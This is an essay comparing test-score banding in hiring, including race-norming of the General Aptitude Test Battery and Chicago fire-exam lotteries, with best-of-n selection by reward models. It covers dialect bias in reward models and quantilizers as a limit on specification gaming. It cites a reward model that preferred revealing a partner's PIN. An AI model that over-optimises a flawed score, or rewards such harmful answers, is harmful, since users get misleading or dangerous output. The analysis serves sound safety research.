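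Murphy, Osten and Myors (1995), in *Modeling the Effects of Banding in Personnel Selection*, varied eight features of the hiring process in every combination. Three of these features were not among the important influences on the share of people hired from each group: the reliability of the test, whether bands were fixed or sliding, and whether selection within a band was top-down or random. The lower-scoring group's share of the applicants explained nearly half of the variation. Differences between the groups in the spread and average of their scores came next, followed by preferential hiring and the proportion of applicants hired.

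Group size explains part of this result, since a group that makes up half the applicants will usually get more of the jobs than one that makes up a tenth. The result is still awkward for both sides, because the design choices they argued about did little to change who was hired, while an explicit preference did more.

Scores given by people often have low reliability. Scherbaum, Dickson and colleagues (2018), in *Creating Test Score Bands for Assessments Involving Ratings*, cite a reliability of 0.61 or less for structured interviews with independent raters. They estimate reliability with generalizability theory, which splits the variation in ratings into parts due to the candidates, the raters, the questions and the combinations of these. The same method works for a panel of LLM judges. A harsh judge doesn't change the ranking if every judge scores every output, because it lowers all the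 scores equally. But if different judges score different outputs, the harshness adds error, because it lowers only the scores of the outputs that judge was assigned.

Scherbaum and colleagues recommend bands of one SED for ratings, since two SEDs would treat most candidates as equal. The advice is reasonable, but their example exaggerates the problem. With a reliability of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 2.30, they calculate an SED of 2.41 and subtract twice that from a top score 2.50 standard deviations above the mean. The resulting band extends to 2.32 standard deviations below the mean and includes nearly everyone. But the 2.41 is in rating points. The SED is 1.05 standard deviations, so the band should stop 0.40 standard deviations above the mean and include about a third of the candidates if scores are normally distributed. A one-SED band would include about 7 percent.

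### Where the camps came closer

In 2001 proponents and critics of banding wrote an article together, *The controversy over score banding in personnel selection* (Campion, Outtz and colleagues, 2001), in which they and neutral observers answered the same ten questions and looked for some consensus. The class notes summarise their positions. Sheldon Zedeck and James Outtz, two of the inventors of banding, called it a useful tool that takes account of measurement error and reduces adverse impact with minimal loss of utility (the value of better job performance). Schmidt still held that the method breaks its own logical principles. Jerard Kehoe, another critic, objected that it ignores real differences in scores.

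Proponents and critics agreed that using bands causes some loss, which the proponents called "minimal." They disagreed about its size and about what an employer gets in return, neither of which can be determined from a standard error.

The neutral observers made the more useful suggestions. Murphy thought bands were suboptimal and that an employer who wants diversity should probably make it one of the selection criteria from the start. In best-of-n, this would mean including the secondary criterion in the score. Suppose a developer would give up one point of quality to save the user 100 words of reading, and so deducts one point per 100 words. If the top output in the pool has 900 words and an expected quality of 14.8, its score is 5.8. If the runner-up has 400 words and an expected quality of 10.8, its score is 6.8 and it wins. If the runner-up has 600 words instead, its score is 4.8 and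 the top output wins.

A band doesn't allow this kind of trade. If the developer always returns the shortest output in the band, the fourth output can beat the top one by being a single word shorter, even though it is expected to be 8.4 points worse. The fifth output is outside the band, so it can never win, however short it is. This is Schmidt's objection in practice. The reply that letter grades have the same defect doesn't help a user who gets the worse answer.

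Robert Guion, the other neutral observer, considered the psychometrics beside the point. He thought an employer should ask which differences matter for its goals, since even a statistically significant difference may not. The same reasoning gives developers a different kind of band. If users don't notice differences of less than 3 points in true quality, a developer can treat outputs as interchangeable when their expected true quality is within 3 points of the top output's. Dividing by the reliability of 0.84 gives a score gap of 3.6 points. The top output typically leads by 4.9 points, so in most pools the developer would just return it. When other outputs do fall within the band, choosing one of them lowers expected true quality by at most 3 points. For a judge with a reliability of 0.07, the same 3 points correspond to a score gap of 43 points, which is more than the whole range of a typical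 pool, so a developer using that judge has no good reason to refuse a shorter or cheaper answer based on its scores.

### Bands based on job performance

Aguinis and colleagues had come close to this idea in 1998, when they proposed to define equality by job performance instead of test scores. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Compute the width of a band on the performance ratings, as C times the SED of those ratings.
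2. Put the top of the band at the highest performance that the test can predict for anyone. The top of the rating scale itself is out of reach, because predictions fall closer to the mean than the scores they come from.
3. Use the regression line that links test scores to performance to find the test scores that correspond to both ends of the band.

Since the last step divides the width by the slope of the regression line, the whole procedure reduces to one formula:

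width = C × SD of test scores × √(2 × (1 − reliability of the ratings)) / validity

The band's width depends heavily on validity. With C set to 1, a validity of 0.60 and a rating reliability of 0.95, the band is 0.53 standard deviations wide and includes about 7 percent of applicants. With a validity of 0.20 and a rating reliability of 0.60, it is 4.47 standard deviations wide and includes over 90 percent. In the article's interview example, the new band covered the top 16.6 percent of applicants, compared with the top 3.4 percent for the traditional band.

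Suppose human raters with a reliability of 0.60 judge the sixteen-output pool on the same quality the reward model is meant to measure. Scores and ratings would then correlate at about 0.71. With C set to 1, the band is 12.6 points wide and includes five outputs, compared with 5.7 points and two outputs under the original formula. A random draw from those five would average 9.0 points above the mean, compared with 12.8 for a draw from the top two.

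*Bounding the concept of test banding* (Hanges et al., 2000) defended the traditional band. According to Aguinis and colleagues, Hanges et al. argued that a test is justified mainly by its content, because the knowledge and skills it measures cause good performance. A careful job analysis can establish that without performance ratings. Hanges et al. also showed that the traditional band almost always lies inside the wider one, so candidates who count as equal on the test usually count as equal in predicted performance too. They also objected that the new method forces employers to pick one measure of performance out of many.

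Aguinis and colleagues replied that the narrow band excludes applicants who would have performed as well as those inside it, and that employers could hardly do without them when unemployment was near 4 percent. They conceded that any measure of performance is imperfect, but argued that it is still closer to what the employer wants than a test score is.

Aguinis and colleagues have the stronger argument when it comes to reward models. An exam for sergeants can sample the duties of the job, and a psychologist can inspect its questions. A reward model's score has no such content to inspect, so comparison with human judgements is the main evidence that it measures quality at all. The worry about shutting out good candidates matters less here, because best-of-n discards fifteen of the sixteen outputs under any selection rule.

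The procedure is right to bring in validity, but its formula has another defect. The width of the band reflects the noise in the raters' judgements more than the uncertainty about which output is better. If a test suite checks code without error, the reliability of the "ratings" is 1. The term under the square root is then zero, so the band has no width, however weakly the reward model predicts the test results. If a developer hires careless raters, the band widens, although the outputs are no more alike than before. Even within the widest band, expected performance still rises with the score.

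### Which standard error belongs in the formula

The remaining dispute concerns the SED itself. Gasperson, Bowler and colleagues (2013), in *A Statistical Correction to 20 years of Banding*, argue that the usual formula answers the wrong question. The standard error of measurement (SEM) describes how far observed scores scatter around a known true score. An employer has the opposite problem, with a known score and an unknown true score. The right quantity is the standard error of estimate, the typical distance between a true score and the estimate made from the observed one. Harvill gives its formula:

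standard error of estimate = SEM × √reliability

Gasperson and colleagues compared hiring decisions under both versions and found substantial differences. The effect on the pool looks modest at first, because the standard error falls from 4 to 3.7 points, the 95 percent band narrows from 11.1 to 10.2 points, and the same four outputs stay inside it.

This correction is incomplete, however, because the standard error of estimate applies to estimated true scores, which lie closer together than observed scores. A 10-point gap in observed scores is only an 8.4-point gap in expected quality. To express the band in observed scores, a developer has to divide its width by the reliability, which gives 12.1 points. Gasperson's earlier thesis also corrected for this pull toward the mean. The full correction makes the band wider than the original, and it just includes the fifth output.

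With a weak scorer, stopping halfway gives absurd results:

| Method | Width at reliability 0.84 | Outputs in the band | Width at reliability 0.07 | Outputs in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 × SED, as usual | 11.1 points | 4 | 27 points | 13 |
| Standard error of estimate only | 10.2 points | 4 | 7 points | 2 |
| Standard error of estimate, divided by reliability | 12.1 points | 5 | about 100 points | 16 |

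The middle row makes the weak scorer look more precise than the good one. The weak scorer's reliability implies that the outputs barely differ in true quality, so its standard error of estimate is small because no estimate can miss by much. Yet its scores are spread over 35 points, and almost all of that spread is noise. Only the last row has a clear meaning. It gives the lead at which the higher-scoring output has a 97.5 percent chance of being truly better, and no realistic lead is large enough for the weak scorer.

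Harvill thinks the usual shortcut of adding and subtracting the SEM around an observed score works well enough if the reliability is reasonably high and the score is not far from the mean. But a band always starts from the most extreme score in the pool.

A test's measurement error also tends to vary with score level. Harvill cites a 1985 study by Feldt, Steffen and Gupta, who tried five methods of estimating the SEM on three tests in two school grades. The SEM peaked in the middle of the score range, and its maximum was often more than twice its minimum. On an exam like that, using a single average SEM makes the band at the top too wide, perhaps by a factor of two, and some of the candidates treated as equal to the leader are measurably worse.

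## Who bears the scorer's errors: the General Aptitude Test Battery and dialect in reward models

Random error can burden one group of applicants more than another even when the test treats every applicant alike. A National Academy of Sciences committee argued this in 1989 about the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US Employment Service used to refer job seekers to employers. The committee wanted to adjust scores by race to compensate, but Congress banned such adjustments in 1991. The dispute helps clarify a newer problem, in which reward models score text in one dialect lower than equivalent text in another. A band, which treats close scores as tied, is poorly suited to this problem because the error is bias rather than random error.

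### Percentiles within each group

The General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) consists of twelve short tests of abilities such as vocabulary, arithmetic and finger dexterity. *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (Gottfredson, 1994) recounts that by 1980 the Employment Service had concluded that the GATB could predict performance in almost every job. But Black applicants scored about one standard deviation below White applicants on average, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. The agency feared that most employers would avoid a test with such a large adverse impact.

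The agency therefore converted each raw score into a percentile within the applicant's own group (Black, Hispanic or other). For many skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 became 79 for a Black applicant, 62 for a Hispanic applicant and 38 for anyone else. The agency then referred applicants in order of percentile. Applicants didn't know about the conversion, and few employers understood it. When the Justice Department threatened to sue, the agency agreed in 1986 to stop expanding the system until the Academy had reviewed it.

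In the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, the committee put the test's average validity, measured against supervisors' ratings, at about 0.30, with most jobs between 0.20 and 0.40. At 0.30, scores account for 9 percent of the variation in performance. An applicant at the 84th percentile on the test has a 62 percent chance of being an above-average worker, and one at the 16th percentile still has a 38 percent chance. A band based on the standard error of measurement (SEM) would omit most of this prediction error.

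### Good workers who fail the test

Suppose two groups of 100 applicants take a test. In both groups, 60 percent of those who pass would do the job well, and so would 40 percent of those who fail. That is roughly what a validity of 0.30 implies when the pass mark is at the average score. The groups differ only in how many people pass:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the test | 50 | 20 |
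| Pass and would do well | 30 | 12 |
| Fail but would do well | 20 | 32 |
| Share of good workers rejected | 20 of 50 (40%) | 32 of 44 (73%) |
| Share of poor workers accepted | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 56 (14%) |

A pass means the same thing in both groups, but a good worker from group B is almost twice as likely to be rejected. Because more of group B scores below the pass mark, the test wrongly rejects more of its good workers and wrongly accepts fewer of its poor ones.

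The committee gave the example of a study of 91 White and 45 Black carpenters who already had jobs. The test would have rejected 11 of the 71 good White carpenters (15 percent) and 8 of the 16 good Black carpenters (50 percent). Sixteen people are too few for a precise rate, and the committee set the cutoffs for "good" and "pass" arbitrarily. But whenever an imperfect test predicts equally well for two groups with different average scores, it rejects good workers from the lower-scoring group more often.

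The committee recommended that the agency keep adjusting scores, either with percentiles within groups or with a formula tied to the test's validity:

points added = (1 − validity²) × gap between the group averages

At a validity of 0.30, the formula closes 91 percent of the gap, so the two methods give nearly the same result. If the test predicted performance perfectly, the formula would add nothing.

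### Two ideas of fairness that conflict

Testing specialists usually call a test fair if a given score predicts the same performance whoever earns it. By that standard the GATB was fair to Black applicants, and if anything it slightly overestimated their performance. Critics of the committee saw no reason to treat applicants with the same score differently when that score predicted the same performance for each of them.

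The committee's standard was that equally good workers should have equal chances of selection. The two standards can both hold only if the test is perfect or the groups have the same distribution of scores and performance. Suppose the employer in the example lowers the pass mark for group B until 50 of its members pass, and 40 percent of the 30 extra people do well. Now 24 of the 44 good workers in group B pass, or 55 percent, close to the 60 percent in group A. But only 48 percent of those who pass in group B do well, compared with 60 percent in group A.

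Gottfredson calculated that, for the carpenters, an adjustment large enough to equalise the chances of good workers would cut the number of good Black carpenters rejected from 8 to 2 but raise the number of poor Black carpenters accepted from 5 to 17. The committee had not reported the second change. She added that the committee's standard contradicts itself, because an adjustment that equalises the chances of good workers generally leaves the chances of poor workers unequal. She also said that John Hunter and Frank Schmidt had helped to discredit the committee's model of fairness in 1976, long before they argued against banding.

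The effect on overall performance was smaller than these counts suggest. The committee modelled an agency that refers 20 percent of majority applicants. Ranking everyone by raw score would refer 4 percent of minority applicants, and ranking by percentile within each group would refer 20 percent. Switching to within-group percentiles would lower the correlation between the score used and job performance from 0.22 to 0.20, losing about a tenth of the benefit of testing, or about a fifth if the test overestimates minority performance. Referring people at random from everyone above a minimum score lost more performance than either adjustment and referred fewer minority applicants.

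These losses look small partly because the modelled validity was low. Gottfredson argued that the committee's methods had understated the GATB's true validity. The committee warned that the same drop in correlation matters much more when an employer has 10 or 20 viable candidates for each opening. A system that returns one of sixteen outputs is in that position.

The committee's arithmetic was right, but it applies to low scorers of every race. If the test predicts equally well for everyone, a White applicant with a low score is as likely to be a good worker as a Black applicant with the same score, yet the adjustment helps only the Black applicant. The committee justified this difference by arguing that a test's failings should not fall most heavily on groups that already suffer from discrimination. That is a reasonable moral argument, but Gottfredson had grounds to object when the committee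 called its case for adjustment scientific.

An employer who wanted only accurate predictions would also use group membership, moving each score toward the average of the applicant's own group, as in the example with two language models. This correction would lower the estimates for Black applicants, whose scores the committee wanted to raise. Gottfredson attributes most of the GATB's overestimate to the test's imperfect reliability, which is the error the correction removes.

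### The 1991 ban and federal policy since 2025

The committee's definition of fairness appeared in the legislative history of a 1990 civil rights bill, which the president vetoed. After the language came to public attention, the sponsors of the next bill, which became the Civil Rights Act of 1991, accepted a ban on adjusting scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The class notes *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification* give a reading of the Act that still allows scoring to use group membership if doing so improves accuracy without increasing adverse impact. That reading would not allow lowering the estimates for a group that already scores lower, because this would increase adverse impact.

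Congress did not ban bands, and Gottfredson expected employers to use them for the same purpose. For the Wonderlic, a short test of mental ability with a reliability of 0.88, she gave a 95 percent band of 0.96 standard deviations. The average scores of Black and White test takers differ by 0.97 standard deviations, so always favouring the lower-scoring group within a band could bring the groups close to parity.

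Much of the pressure to adjust scores came from disparate-impact law. Under *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employer can be liable for a test that disproportionately excludes one group, even unintentionally, unless the test is related to the job. The federal government now largely opposes this doctrine. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). In December the Justice Department rescinded parts of its rules on federally funded programmes, arguing that the underlying law prohibits only intentional discrimination.

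The department went further in June 2026. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) are unconstitutional because they push employers toward decisions based on race. The office would presume that aptitude tests are job-related and require an employer to show only that a test rationally serves a valid business purpose.

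Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that the EEOC rescinded two nearly 40-year-old guidance documents on June 30. The agency has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The doctrine still applies outside these agencies. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion doesn't amend the statute or end private lawsuits or state-law claims. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the government's lawyers misdescribed the standard of proof and misread the statute (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact*, 2026).

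The Supreme Court may also address the issue. In October 2026 it agreed to hear a case about admissions to four selective middle schools in Maryland (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). The justices will decide whether a group that says a race-neutral policy targeted it must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination.

The June opinion makes strict ranking by an aptitude test easier for an employer to defend. It also makes using a band riskier, because the government's lawyers regard even a neutral rule as intentional discrimination if an employer adopts it to change the racial balance. The federal guidelines they called unlawful include those that helped San Francisco defend its band.

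### Outputs have no claim, but users do

The unequal-burden argument doesn't apply to outputs, because a good answer isn't harmed when a reward model ranks it second. It applies to people because a good carpenter who fails a test can lose a job. If a system draws answers from a strong and a weak language model, it will reject more of the weak model's good answers, but this wrongs nobody. The developer can therefore use whatever predicts quality, including correcting each score toward its group's average, which would be very objectionable if done to people.

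The people with a claim are the users, who may get worse answers because the reward model misjudges text in their dialect or because it has learned other people's preferences. Suppose 70 percent of annotators prefer an answer that takes one side of a dispute, and 30 percent prefer the opposite answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this split gives a reward gap of 0.85. Best-of-n then always returns the majority's answer, so the minority always get the answer they like less, even though the reward model has made no error about the annotators as a whole. An even lottery between the two answers would give the minority their preferred answer half the time, but the share of all users who get the answer they prefer would fall from 70 to 50 percent. Finding out what each user wants would be better than either rule.

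Employment law doesn't govern which answer a chatbot returns to a customer. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, gave up its own disparate-impact cases in August 2026. For now, developers who want to know whether their scorer serves some users worse will mostly have to check for themselves.

### Reward models and African American Language

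In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak, with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. They then used software to rewrite the prompts and answers in African American Language, following rules that speakers of the dialect had checked.

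All 17 models picked the preferred answer less often in the rewritten version. Average accuracy fell from 78 to 74 percent, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one case, the reward model preferred a refusal when a prompt in mainstream English asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone, but preferred the answer that gave out the number when the prompt read "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

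A four-point gap in accuracy can produce a larger gap in how much users gain from best-of-n selection. If the pairs were random draws from a single pool with normally distributed scores, 78 percent accuracy would mean a correlation of 0.77 between score and quality, and 74 percent would mean 0.68. Best-of-n would achieve 77 percent of the possible improvement for one group of users and 68 percent for the other. RewardBench pairs are not random draws, so this is only a rough guide.

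A band can't repair this loss, because the scores contain less information about quality for speakers of African American Language. If a developer sized the band separately for each dialect, theirs would be wider. The developer would then select more of the answers they receive by lottery or a secondary criterion, so their service could get even worse.

The researchers also compared the scores of the same answer in the two dialects. On the rewritten texts, every model gave mainstream English higher scores on average, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03 (0.8 is conventionally considered large). This was true even when the prompt was in African American Language, so selecting answers by these scores would steer the conversation away from the user's dialect.

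The evidence from human-written text is much less clear. On 2,365 pairs, mostly social media posts with mainstream English versions, six models significantly preferred mainstream English and nine preferred African American Language. These texts are unlike a chatbot's answers, and the models scored them without a prompt. But the rewritten answers may also have lost points for sounding unnatural, since reviewers had rated such rewriting only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. So the drop in accuracy is better established than a general penalty on the dialect, although both results depend on the rewriting.

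### A penalty wider than the band

A penalty on dialect changes the ranking only when the pool mixes dialects, and its effect then grows with the number of candidates. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10 before the reward model subtracts 8 points from every output in the user's dialect. With one output in each of two dialects, the output in the user's dialect ranks first 29 percent of the time. With eight in each, an output in the user's dialect ranks first only 17 percent of the time, because the winner comes from the top of the distribution, where a fixed penalty has a larger effect.

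A band helps to some extent. Take two outputs of equal true quality, one in the user's dialect and one in mainstream English, with the SEM of 4 and the 95 percent band of 11.1 points from the sixteen-output pool. The table gives the chance that the system returns the one in the user's dialect:

| Penalty on the dialect | Top score wins | Lottery within the band | User's dialect preferred within the band |
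|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 50% | 98% |
| 4 points | 24% | 45% | 89% |
| 8 points | 8% | 35% | 71% |
| 12 points | 2% | 22% | 44% |
| 20 points | under 1% | 3% | 6% |

The lottery nearly cancels a 4-point penalty, but in a full pool of sixteen it lowers quality by 4.7 points on average, whether or not a dialect is involved. Once the penalty exceeds the width of the band, the output in the user's dialect usually falls outside the band, and even a rule that always picks that dialect within the band returns the other output most of the time.

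A constant penalty adds nothing to the SED, so making it larger doesn't widen the band either. A reward model could take 20 points off every output in a dialect and still look as precise as before.

### Correcting the scorer

If the developer knew the penalty exactly and added it back, the two outputs would each win half the time in every row of the table. The system could still select by score and keep the full benefit of best-of-n. Adding points to one group's scores resembles what the Employment Service did, but the reason is different. The GATB gave lower scores to groups whose members also did somewhat worse on the job on average, and a given score predicted about the same performance in each group. A reward model that penalises dialect gives different scores to answers of the same quality, which fails the critics' own standard of fairness. Someone who agrees with Gottfredson about the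 GATB can therefore still support correcting the reward model.

The correction has to be accurate. If it is 2 points too small, the output in the user's dialect wins 36 percent of the time. That is better than a lottery when the original penalty was 12 points, but no better when it was 8. The size of the penalty also differs between models, and it often changed sign on the human-written texts. A developer who applied the average from the rewritten texts to every model could easily overcorrect.

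Alternatively, a developer could translate every output into mainstream English before scoring it, then return the original version of the winner. The reward model would then have no dialect to penalise, though translation mistakes would add random error. Training on more preferences from speakers of the dialect is a more thorough remedy, since it could also improve accuracy. Mire and colleagues suggest that the shortage of text in the dialect in training data explains part of the drop, but they warn that more data won't remove biases the underlying language model has already learned.

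Developers need to know what users want before they correct the scores. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. For those users, a lower score for an answer in dialect may be correct. Other users may prefer answers in dialect, and ratings from annotators who don't speak it can't show what either group wants.

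## Drawing lots among the top scorers: Chicago's fire examinations and quantilizers

A city that treats close scores as equal still has to choose among the people who have them. San Francisco used secondary criteria. Chicago's fire department tried a lottery for new recruits. Between 2001 and 2011, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, discussed bands or lotteries in three cases against Chicago. The fairness argument for a lottery depends on the claims of the people in the draw, so it doesn't apply well to a language model's outputs. But a random draw also limits the damage a mistaken score can do, for outputs as well as people.

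### Half a point and ten points

In the first case, *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. City of Chicago*, white firefighters challenged promotions the department had made under an affirmative-action plan, and lost. The department had grouped exam scores into bands and treated everyone within a band as tied. One plaintiff argued that this was race norming, the adjustment of scores by race that Congress banned in 1991. The San Francisco court had left that question open. Posner (2001) concluded that banding is not race norming in itself, but would be if an employer adopted it to make lower Black scores seem higher.

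Posner described bands as a normal way to simplify scores by "eliminating meaningless gradations". On a 200-question exam marked out of 100, a student who gets 199 right earns 99.5. A school that reports whole numbers has to put that student with the 99s or the 100s. Letter grades group scores more coarsely, with everything from 90 to 100 counting as an A.

The opinion's two examples differ more than it suggests. Suppose the exam is as accurate as the scorer of the sixteen-output pool, with a reliability of 0.84 and a standard error of measurement (SEM) of 4 points. A candidate with a half-point lead is then the better one 53 percent of the time, and choosing the other lowers the expected true score by 0.4 points. For a ten-point lead, the figures are 95 percent and 8.4 points. Posner's argument supports rounding scores, but an employer would need another reason to treat 90 and 100 as equal.

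Posner had better reason to say that bands make more sense when the candidates have similar abilities. In the pool of more similar outputs, where the same scorer's reliability is only 0.36, a five-point gap in scores corresponds to 1.8 points of true quality, compared with 4.2 points in the more varied pool.

### A draw within five-point bands

The second case concerned a 1986 exam for fire lieutenants. Black and Hispanic firefighters made up 29 percent of those who took it but only 12 percent of the 300 highest scorers. The department decided it couldn't promote in strict order of score, because its expert put the SEM at 3.5 points. Instead it drew up one list for white candidates and another for Black and Hispanic candidates, and made 29 percent of its promotions from the second. When white firefighters sued, the city replied that federal testing guidelines had left it no choice.

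Easterbrook (2004), in *Biondo v. City of Chicago*, pointed out that the fire department could have treated all scores from 96 to 100 as identical and promoted people from that group by lot. After promoting everyone in that group, it could have drawn from those who scored 91 to 95, and so on down the list. This would have accounted for the exam's limited accuracy without using race. Easterbrook also noted that the department had promoted in rank order within each of its two lists, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that rank order was indefensible.

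The suggestion was only an example of an alternative to the two lists, and the court had no evidence about how such a lottery would work. The suggested bands are narrower than the published method would give. With an SEM of 3.5, the standard error of the difference (SED) is 4.9 points, so a 95 percent band is 9.7 points wide. The scores 96 and 100 are 4 points apart, which corresponds to a 58 percent band. Narrow bands lose less information, but these have fixed edges, so a candidate with 95 waits behind everyone with 96.

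The opinion also makes the exam sound more precise than the expert's figure implies. According to the opinion, someone who scores 80 is liable to score anywhere from 76.5 to 83.5 on a similar test with no change in skill. But both tests contain error, so almost half of the people who took a second test would score more than 3.5 points from their first score.

The lottery would probably have done little to reduce the disparity that worried the department. The department promoted 209 people from the exam. Drawing lots within fixed bands changes who is promoted only in the last band reached, because everyone in the earlier bands is promoted anyway, so most of the 209 would have been the same people as under strict ranking.

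### Eleven draws from one pool

Chicago held a lottery after its 1995 entrance exam for firefighters. It rated applicants who scored 89 or more as highly qualified, and those who scored 65 to 88 as qualified but told them that they were unlikely to get a job. Between May 1996 and November 2001, the city hired eleven groups of recruits, picking at random from the highly qualified applicants until it had used up that pool. The cutoff therefore determined who could start work at all, and the draw affected only when a high scorer could start.

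The city conceded that the cutoff had a disparate impact on Black applicants but argued that it was job-related and necessary. The trial judge disagreed, and the city didn't appeal that finding. Easterbrook (2011) upheld the judgment in *Lewis v. City of Chicago* for every group of hires except the first, after a dispute about filing deadlines had reached the Supreme Court. The trial court's relief had included jobs for 132 of the applicants.

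The city lost because of the cutoff, but the lottery made its position worse. Random draws from one pool tend to have the same mix of people as the pool, so each group of recruits had the same disparate impact as the cutoff. Easterbrook wrote that hiring in rank order would have changed the case. The applicants would have had to examine each round of hiring separately, and some rounds might have had no disparate impact. The city might also have been able to justify hiring people who scored 100 before people who scored 85, even if it couldn't justify hiring people who scored 90 before people who scored 88.

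This is the most extreme form of the cliff at the edge of a band. The city treated scores of 89 and 100 the same, but put every applicant with 89 ahead of every applicant with 88. If the 1995 exam was as accurate as the scorer of the sixteen-output pool, an applicant with 100 was truly better than one with 89 about 96 percent of the time, while an applicant with 89 was truly better than one with 88 only about 56 percent of the time.

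### Equal chances, favouritism and lost information

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) bases its case for lotteries on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. In Broome's theory, people have a claim to something when fairness requires that they receive it. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to one without a lottery ignores the other's claim. A lottery gives both a chance, which Broome regards as the next best thing to the kidney. If one claim is slightly stronger, Broome would give that patient better odds but still leave the other some chance.

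Chicago's 1995 lottery fails this test, both because applicants who scored 100 had no better odds than those who scored 89 and because those who scored 88 had no chance.

The courts also treat a chance as having value. In *Biondo*, Easterbrook explained that if four people lose an equal chance at one job, each should receive a quarter of its benefits. Juries had found that most of the nineteen plaintiffs would certainly have become captains if the department had promoted them on time. The court threw out those findings, partly because only 136 of the 528 lieutenants who took the next captain's exam had won promotion. This gives some support to the idea that a chance matters, though the law was compensating people for expected income, not for unfairness as Broome understands it.

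A lottery also has the practical advantage of removing discretion. Criteria such as professional conduct require someone to judge each candidate, and that person may have favourites. Outsiders can also check a draw by comparing the people selected with the mix that chance would produce. Jain and colleagues don't accept the inconsistency of human judges as a substitute for a lottery, because human bias tends to concentrate bad outcomes on the same groups.

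They also argue that a lottery would help people whom many employers reject for the same reason. More than 60 percent of the hundred largest American companies use the same vendor's hiring software, so an applicant it scores too low may be rejected by all of them. In simulations with more than two employers, the share of people rejected by every employer fell by over 20 percent when the employers used a lottery near the cutoff. The employers' expected benefit fell by about 2 percent.

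A lottery can pick the wrong person even when the test reliably identifies the better candidate. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected to Broome that a weighted lottery can be very unfair when one claim is far stronger than the other. In Jain and colleagues' version of the objection, a patient with a 99 percent chance of survival loses a donor kidney to a patient with a 1 percent chance. To avoid this, they would give the strongest candidates their places outright and draw lots only among people near the cutoff.

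They tried this on Swiss data about unemployed people, with places in a support programme for a quarter of them. When all the places went to the people with the highest predicted risk, 63 percent of those chosen stayed unemployed for at least a year. When half the places were assigned this way and a lottery filled the rest, that share fell by only 0.8 percentage points.

Basing the lottery odds on the model's uncertainty did better still. Jain and colleagues retrained each model eleven times on different halves of the data. People whom every version ranked in the top quarter received a place, and the others entered a draw with odds based on how many versions had ranked them there. For one type of model, this assigned almost a third of the places by lottery with a loss of 0.2 points. Assigning the same share by a lottery near the cutoff led to a loss of 0.6 points.

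These losses are small partly because the lottery swaps people with similar predictions, and the strongest candidates get places without entering it. Best-of-n selects only one output, so it can't reserve places for the strongest ones.

Outputs also have no claims for a lottery to respect, and a lottery can create a new unfairness among users. Two people who send the same prompt might receive the first and the fourth output in the pool, and the second person's answer would be worse by 8.4 points of expected quality through luck alone. For outputs, only the question of robustness remains.

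### How a quantilizer chooses

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, proposed a lottery for this purpose in the paper *Quantilizers* (2016). Taylor was worried about systems that push an imperfect goal to its extreme. MIRI's summary of the proposal, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. The highest-scoring of all possible strategies may be one that no sensible person would try.

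A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over possible choices, which might be the actions people usually take in the case of an agent, and is the language model's outputs before any selection in the case of best-of-n. It ranks these possibilities by score, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of them at random. When q is 1, this is an ordinary draw from the base distribution. When q is 0.1, the quantilizer picks from the top tenth, and as q approaches 0, it approaches always picking the highest scorer.

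Picking at random from the top four of sixteen outputs is a quantilizer with q equal to one quarter. Easterbrook wanted the same kind of draw because the exam couldn't separate the candidates, while Taylor wanted it because the highest score might be badly wrong.

### Why the limit holds

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of an ordinary draw. To prove this, let p(y) be the probability that an ordinary draw produces output y, and let h(y) ≥ 0 be the harm that y does.

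The outputs in the top fraction have a total chance of q under ordinary sampling. The quantilizer picks only from them, so their chances now have to add up to 1, and each one grows by a factor of 1/q. An output on the boundary may grow by less, and every output below it has no chance at all. So for every output:

chance under the quantilizer ≤ p(y) / q

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states this step as a lemma. Multiplying both sides by h(y) and adding up over all outputs gives the result:

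expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ expected harm of an ordinary draw / q

The scores determine which outputs are in the top fraction, but the limit doesn't depend on them, so it holds even if the most harmful outputs score highest.

The same reasoning works when a system generates n outputs and picks one of the top k at random. The expected harm is the total harm in the top k divided by k. That total can't exceed the harm in the whole pool, which is on average n times the harm of one ordinary draw. The expected harm is therefore at most n/k times that of an ordinary draw, or four times for the top four of sixteen.

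No other rule with the same limit can achieve a higher average score than a quantilizer. A rule that raises any output's chance of selection by more than a factor of 1/q breaks the limit when that output is the only harmful one. Within that restriction, a quantilizer maximizes the average score by giving the top-scoring outputs as much chance as the limit allows and the others none.

### One harmful output in a thousand

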